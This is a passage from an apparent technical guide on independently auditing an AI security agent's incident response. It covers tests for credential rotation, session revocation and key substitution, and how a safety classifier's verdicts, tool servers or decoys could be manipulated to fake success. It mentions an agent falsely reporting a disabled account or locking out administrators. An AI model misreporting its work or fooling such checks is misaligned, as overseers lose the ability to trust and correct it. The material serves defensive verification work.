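Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper called it through OpenRouter, a routing service. Whoever controls such a service could change a verdict of "unsafe" to "safe" without affecting the attestation. Jin and colleagues suggest checking for a specific server certificate, which would prove that the wrapper had connected to the router but not that the verdict came from Llama Guard.

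They warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. The system also does not prove the result of an action. A security agent's message that it has disabled the service account could pass the guardrail and carry a valid proof even if the account was still active.

### Testing the database and the identity service

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) divides agent systems into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. If so, better records of the agent's behaviour won't reveal a change someone made inside the identity service, and the auditor has to test the systems the agent was supposed to change.

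| Test | Manipulation it can catch | How it could pass wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to the orders database with the old password and expect refusal | A suppressed rotation, or a restored backup | A firewall blocks the auditor, or the test reaches another server |
| Use a session from before the revocation, from another network | A blocked revocation signal, or a restored session | The session has expired anyway, or that network is blocked |
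| Compare the public key installed at the identity service with the attested one | A key substituted after attestation | The service also accepts a second key |
| Look for new identities, credentials and permissions | An account the attacker created as a way back in | The attacker created it before the auditor's starting list |

A refusal is good evidence only if a similar request that should succeed does succeed. Before trying the leaked password, the auditor should log in to the same database from the same machine with a test account. If the test login fails, the network or server may be at fault, and a refusal of the leaked password would not show that the rotation worked.

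Containment can cause another false success. If the agent locked the database login, the database will refuse the leaked password even though nobody has changed it. The password would work again as soon as an administrator unlocked the login, so the auditor should repeat the test after that. If the company uses alternating-users rotation, the auditor should also test both database users.

The session test needs a session or token from before the revocation, perhaps one that investigators kept as evidence. If a token is valid from 10:14 to 11:14, a refusal at 10:25 suggests that the revocation worked, but a refusal at 11:20 doesn't, because the token would have expired by then anyway. Acceptance at 10:25 may reflect the usual delay in an offline check, but it means the intruder still has access. Testing from a second network can reveal servers that never received the revocation. The auditor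 should also try the refresh token.

The key comparison has to use the key that the identity service accepts, because someone may have changed the service's copy while the company's registry still holds the right key. The auditor should list every key the service accepts for the tool client, then send a harmless request signed with the old key and check that the service refuses it. None of these checks would catch a forged attestation, because the attested and installed keys would match.

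A search for new identities should start from a list made before the leak. The search should cover service accounts, API keys and new permissions on old accounts, since an intruder can return without creating an account for a person. The auditor should also confirm that the incident team and the emergency administrators can still log in, because an agent could lock them out and still pass all four tests in the table.

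Each result applies only to the moment of the test. The auditor should repeat the tests an hour later and again the next day, because an automatic routine or a restored backup could reverse a successful revocation.

### Separate credentials and an independent path

If the auditor runs these tests through the agent's tool server, whoever controls that server can answer every login attempt with "access denied" without contacting the database. The auditor would conclude that the rotation had succeeded while the intruder could still log in with the old password.

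To test whether access was revoked, the auditor needs a machine and network connection that the agent's administrators don't control. The auditor should also get the database's address and certificate from a separate source, because an edited address could send the test to a decoy that refuses everyone. The auditor should take the account name from the original alert and the approved request, since the agent's report may contain the wrong one.

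If the auditor shared the agent's credential, the auditor's actions would look the same as the agent's in the target's logs, and anyone who disabled the credential would stop the audit too. The auditor's own account needs only read access to the directory and the logs. For the login tests, the auditor needs only the old credentials and a test account with no access to customer data.

An attacker who recognises the auditor's address might reject the old password only when it comes from that address, much as some routers behaved normally until a trigger appeared. Running tests at irregular times and from several networks makes this deception harder.

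A separate path doesn't help if the attacker controls the identity service, because the attacker can return a false list of accounts to everyone. Testing whether the old session still works at the orders database then gives better evidence than reading the directory, provided someone else runs the database. If one administrator controls both, the auditor needs evidence that administrator doesn't control, such as a network provider's record of connections to the database.
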